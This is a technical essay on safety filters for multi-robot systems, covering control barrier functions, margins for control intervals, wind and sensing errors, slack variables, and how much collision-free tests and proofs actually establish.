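Two robots approach the crossing. Walls block their view of each other and they can't communicate, but their clocks agree. Each is equally likely to arrive at any of the same ten whole seconds, independently of the other, and can enter only on a whole second. They arrive together in 10% of cases. If they could communicate by radio, one robot would wait 1 second in those cases, so the total delay would average 0.1 seconds.

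Without a radio, the robots have to divide up the seconds in advance, because if both were ever allowed to enter in the same second, they would sometimes collide. At least one robot must therefore stay out in each second, and if it arrives then, it waits at least 1 second. Averaged over the ten arrival times, the total delay is at least 1 second. Taking alternate seconds achieves this minimum.

The robots take 0.9 seconds longer without radios. This delay is an unavoidable result of the safety constraint if the robots can't carry radios, but avoidable conservatism if they can. A claim about how much safety reduces performance therefore has to specify what the agents can know.

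*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* argues that safety does not inherently reduce performance. The experiments largely support this for agents that know enough about each other. Jankovic and Santillo's predictor-corrector agents and Xu and colleagues' cars were about as fast without central control as with it.

But those agents could observe each other's motion, and the cars could communicate. The robots behind the walls can do neither, so better filters and more training can't bring their average delay below 1 second.

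## How much do a proof and a collision-free test establish?

A safety proof applies only while its assumptions hold, and real robots often break some of them. Engineers can guard against most of these failures with a larger margin or a fallback maneuver, but each of these takes up space or slows the robots down. Tests can cover what the proof leaves out, but only for conditions like the ones tested.

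### Control in steps

Two drones closing at 2 m/s get 0.2 m closer during a 0.1-second control interval. With the braking limits of Choi and colleagues, they need 2 m to stop. Suppose a simple controller lets them fly freely while they are more than 2.5 m apart. If they are 2.51 m apart at one check, they are only 2.31 m apart at the next, and even full braking then leaves them 0.31 m apart, less than the required 0.5 m.

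The controller therefore has to start braking once less than 2.2 m remains, which is enough at top speed. A pair closing at 1.9 m/s and still speeding up needs an extra 0.39 m instead of 0.2 m, because speeding up also lengthens the braking distance.

*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) turns this kind of margin into a general condition. The controller predicts h at the next check and requires it to exceed the usual discrete limit by δ. The value of δ must be at least the product of the interval's length, the fastest rate at which the state can change, and the most h can change per unit change in the state. For the two drones, that is 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 m. If h can change by at most 0.2 m during an interval and is at least 0.2 m at the end, it can't have been negative in between.

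A more detailed calculation can reduce the margin. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, use the fastest rate η at which dh/dt can fall during an interval of length T. At each check, they require

dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T)h + ηT/2

with γ between 0 and 1. After a time τ within the interval, it follows that

h(τ) ≥ (1 − γτ/T)h(0) + (ητ/2)(T − τ)

Neither term can be negative, so the robot is safe throughout the interval. But the condition may keep the robot out of a strip along the edge of the safe set. The strip's width, measured in h, is ηT²/(2γ), so a control interval ten times shorter makes the strip 100 times narrower.

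Breeden and colleagues compared this condition with looser ones for a simulated robot that had to drive around an obstacle with a radius of 10 units. The table shows the smallest strip each condition can achieve:

| Condition | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 | T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier published condition | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
| Same approach with a tighter bound on the robot's movement | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
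| Condition based on η | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

All three conditions have valid proofs. But with T = 0.1, the robot turned away from its target under the first two. In a second test, the robot got through a corridor 0.3 units wide under the condition based on η but stopped under every other condition. The obstacles and the robot were the same each time, so the loose bounds caused the lost performance.

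Another option is to accept a slightly weaker guarantee. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that if the error from holding each command is small enough, the state stays within a slightly enlarged safe set. For the drones, this could mean a guaranteed distance of 0.45 m instead of 0.5 m. This does not reduce performance, but it is acceptable only if the original distance included a margin for error.

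Commands can also take effect late. Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, build the safe set around a fallback controller that also updates only once per interval. The safe set depends on the fallback maneuver, so if the fallback is to brake in a straight line, the set excludes states from which only swerving would prevent a collision.

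### Wind, sensors and the starting state

Suppose wind pushes two velocity-controlled robots toward each other at up to 0.1 m/s each. A filter that ignores the wind can let h fall to −0.2/α, which with α = 1 means that the robots come 20 cm too close. A disturbance-aware filter adds the 0.2 m/s to the barrier condition:

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0.2

where dh/dt is the rate calculated without wind. The robots now stay safe in the worst wind, but in calm air they stop 20 cm farther apart than necessary. Doubling α halves this distance, at the price of harder braking.

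Sensing errors require similar margins. If the position data are 0.1 seconds old, drones closing at 2 m/s may be 0.2 m closer than they appear, and an error of 5 cm in each drone's position can add another 0.1 m. Together with the 0.2 m for the control interval, the extra margin is 0.5 m, which doubles the required distance. A fixed floor area then has room for only about a quarter as many drones. A hard constraint has to allow for all these errors being at their worst at once, even though that will rarely happen.

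The proofs also assume a safe starting state, and this assumption can fail mid-flight if sensing range is limited. The drones of Choi and colleagues detect neighbors within 4 m, but a drone that meets a neighbor head-on at top speed needs 4.5 m if the neighbor might not cooperate, as in the earlier example with two carts. The pair is therefore already outside the worst-case safe set when the neighbor comes into view. The drone can avoid this by flying slower. At speed v toward a neighbor that keeps coming at 1 m/s, it needs (1 + v)² + 0.5 m. This fits within 4 m if v is at most 0.87 m/s, so the drone has to fly 13% slower even when no neighbor is there.

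### Neighbors that don't cooperate and filters that give way

A filter can allow for a neighbor that reacts late, a case between full cooperation and the worst case. If the neighbor starts braking one second after the first drone, the pair needs 3.5 m, compared with 2.5 m if both brake at once. This allowance adds half as much distance as preparing for a neighbor that never brakes, but it fails if the neighbor takes longer than a second to start braking.

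Choi and colleagues point out that collision-avoidance systems on airliners assume a conflict involves no more than two aircraft. Earlier traffic planning normally ensures this. Their air taxi simulations represent an emergency without that planning, so the assumption is much weaker there.

Many filters use a slack variable s for cases where no permitted action satisfies the barrier condition. It measures how far the chosen action falls short. For acceleration-controlled robots, the filter of Gadipudi and colleagues adds a penalty of 5,000 × s², which keeps s close to zero when some permitted action meets the condition. When none does, no penalty can bring s to zero. For example, the two carts could manage only half of the required 2 m/s², so s would be at least 1 m/s² however large the penalty.

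Smaller gains can avoid some of these cases. Gadipudi and colleagues show that a robot heading straight for an obstacle as fast as the condition allows needs no slack if α₁ times its top speed is at most its maximum acceleration. Their robots meet this requirement, since they need 4 m/s² and have 6 m/s² available. The same requirement would limit α₁ to 0.5 for two of Choi and colleagues' drones, so the drones would have to start braking early.

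Slack is still needed in other states, such as when a robot is already coasting toward an obstacle too fast. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore claim no guarantee for training with acceleration control, although they recorded no collisions during that training. A filter that always returns an action can look more reliable than one that sometimes reports failure, so it helps to record how often the slack was above zero.

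Recorded data can also help check the proof. Gadipudi and colleagues tested the main inequality for velocity-controlled robots at 28 million points along unfiltered runs, and it held at every point. All 724 collisions followed errors so large that the theorem didn't rule out a collision. These results make a mistake in the algebra or the code less likely, but they don't show that the errors will stay small in new situations.

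### What zero collisions can show

If a policy collides with probability p in each run, the probability of no collision in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, so n runs without a collision give a 95% upper confidence bound on p of about 3/n. The bound is 1% for 300 runs and 0.17% for 1,800 runs.

Gadipudi and colleagues ran 300 episodes in each of six settings and saw no collisions. Together, the 1,800 episodes support a bound of 0.17% on the collision rate for an equal mix of the settings, but not for each setting separately. Suppose the true collision rate is 0.9% in the most crowded setting and zero in the other five. The chance of seeing no collisions is then 0.991³⁰⁰, or about 7%. For robots that will be used in the crowded setting, the relevant bound is the 1% from that setting's 300 episodes.

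The episodes within a setting aren't fully independent evidence either, because they came from three training runs, each tested 100 times. We learn a lot about those three policies from them but little about the training method. Even if all three policies are safe, up to 63% of training runs could produce an unsafe one, since at that rate three runs would still have a 5% chance (0.37³) of all producing safe policies.

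Flights provide even less statistical evidence because there are so few. The two successful flights with five drones are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%, but they do show that the policy can work on real hardware.

Safety targets for aircraft have to be far stricter. If a regulator allowed at most one collision per 10 million flight hours, showing compliance by testing alone would take about 30 million flight hours without a collision. Choi and colleagues' air taxi simulations of the full method cover about 98 vehicle-hours in total and include violations of the required separation. Such a violation is usually not a collision, so estimating a collision rate would also require knowing how often violations lead to collisions. Choi and colleagues note that there is no single global standard yet for the required separation.

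### How reliable are the comparisons?

Small numbers of collisions also make it hard to compare methods. Suppose one method has no collisions in 300 runs and another has three in 300. If both were equally safe and there were three collisions in total, all three would occur with the second method about one time in eight.

In the DGPPO tests by Zhang and colleagues, each safety rate is calculated from three trained policies, 32 starting conditions and usually three agents, which makes 288 agent runs. One collision between two agents lowers the rate by 0.7 percentage points. The rates are precise enough to separate DGPPO from clearly unsafe methods, but not to rank two methods that are both close to 100%.

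The safety measures also differ, which can change how methods rank. A long near miss between two drones raises Choi and colleagues' near-collision rate a lot, while a brief collision barely raises it.

Authors also have to adapt older methods to their own tasks, and their choices can affect the ranking. Zhang and colleagues gave MAPPO-Lagrangian a graph neural network like their own, which makes the comparison fairer. Gadipudi and colleagues extended CBF-RL from single robots to teams and tried three weights for its barrier reward (0.3, 1 and 3), with one training run each. The largest weight led to the fewest collisions, so an even larger one might have done better. Gadipudi and colleagues explored their own method's settings much more thoroughly. This uneven tuning makes the size of the gap between the methods uncertain, but it doesn't explain the whole gap, since the adapted CBF-RL also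 failed to reach most goals in crowded scenes.

Tests by other research groups, such as Choi and colleagues' comparison with DGPPO, are especially valuable. That comparison isn't a replication, because they changed the task. They also gave both methods the same number of simulation steps, which may have put DGPPO at a disadvantage because it uses half of its runs to train the certificate. Still, DGPPO's near-collisions with eight drones show that a safety rate measured in one environment may not carry over to another.

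*Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists communication and the transfer of theoretical guarantees to practice among the field's open challenges. Later flight tests have only partly addressed these challenges, since Choi and colleagues and Gadipudi and colleagues both used motion capture instead of onboard sensing. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't examine the effect of a limited communication range.

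Gadipudi and colleagues' drones also flew in a scaled-down copy of the training arena at half the pace. Their top speed along each axis was 0.375 m/s, compared with 2 m/s in training, so two drones meeting head-on along one axis got at most 7.5 cm closer between commands. The policy received the commanded velocities instead of measured ones, and in three of the 18 flights the obstacles were virtual. The drones followed their commands to within 2.4 cm at least 95% of the time. These flights are good evidence that the policy can control real drones at low speed, but they barely test the assumptions about sensing.
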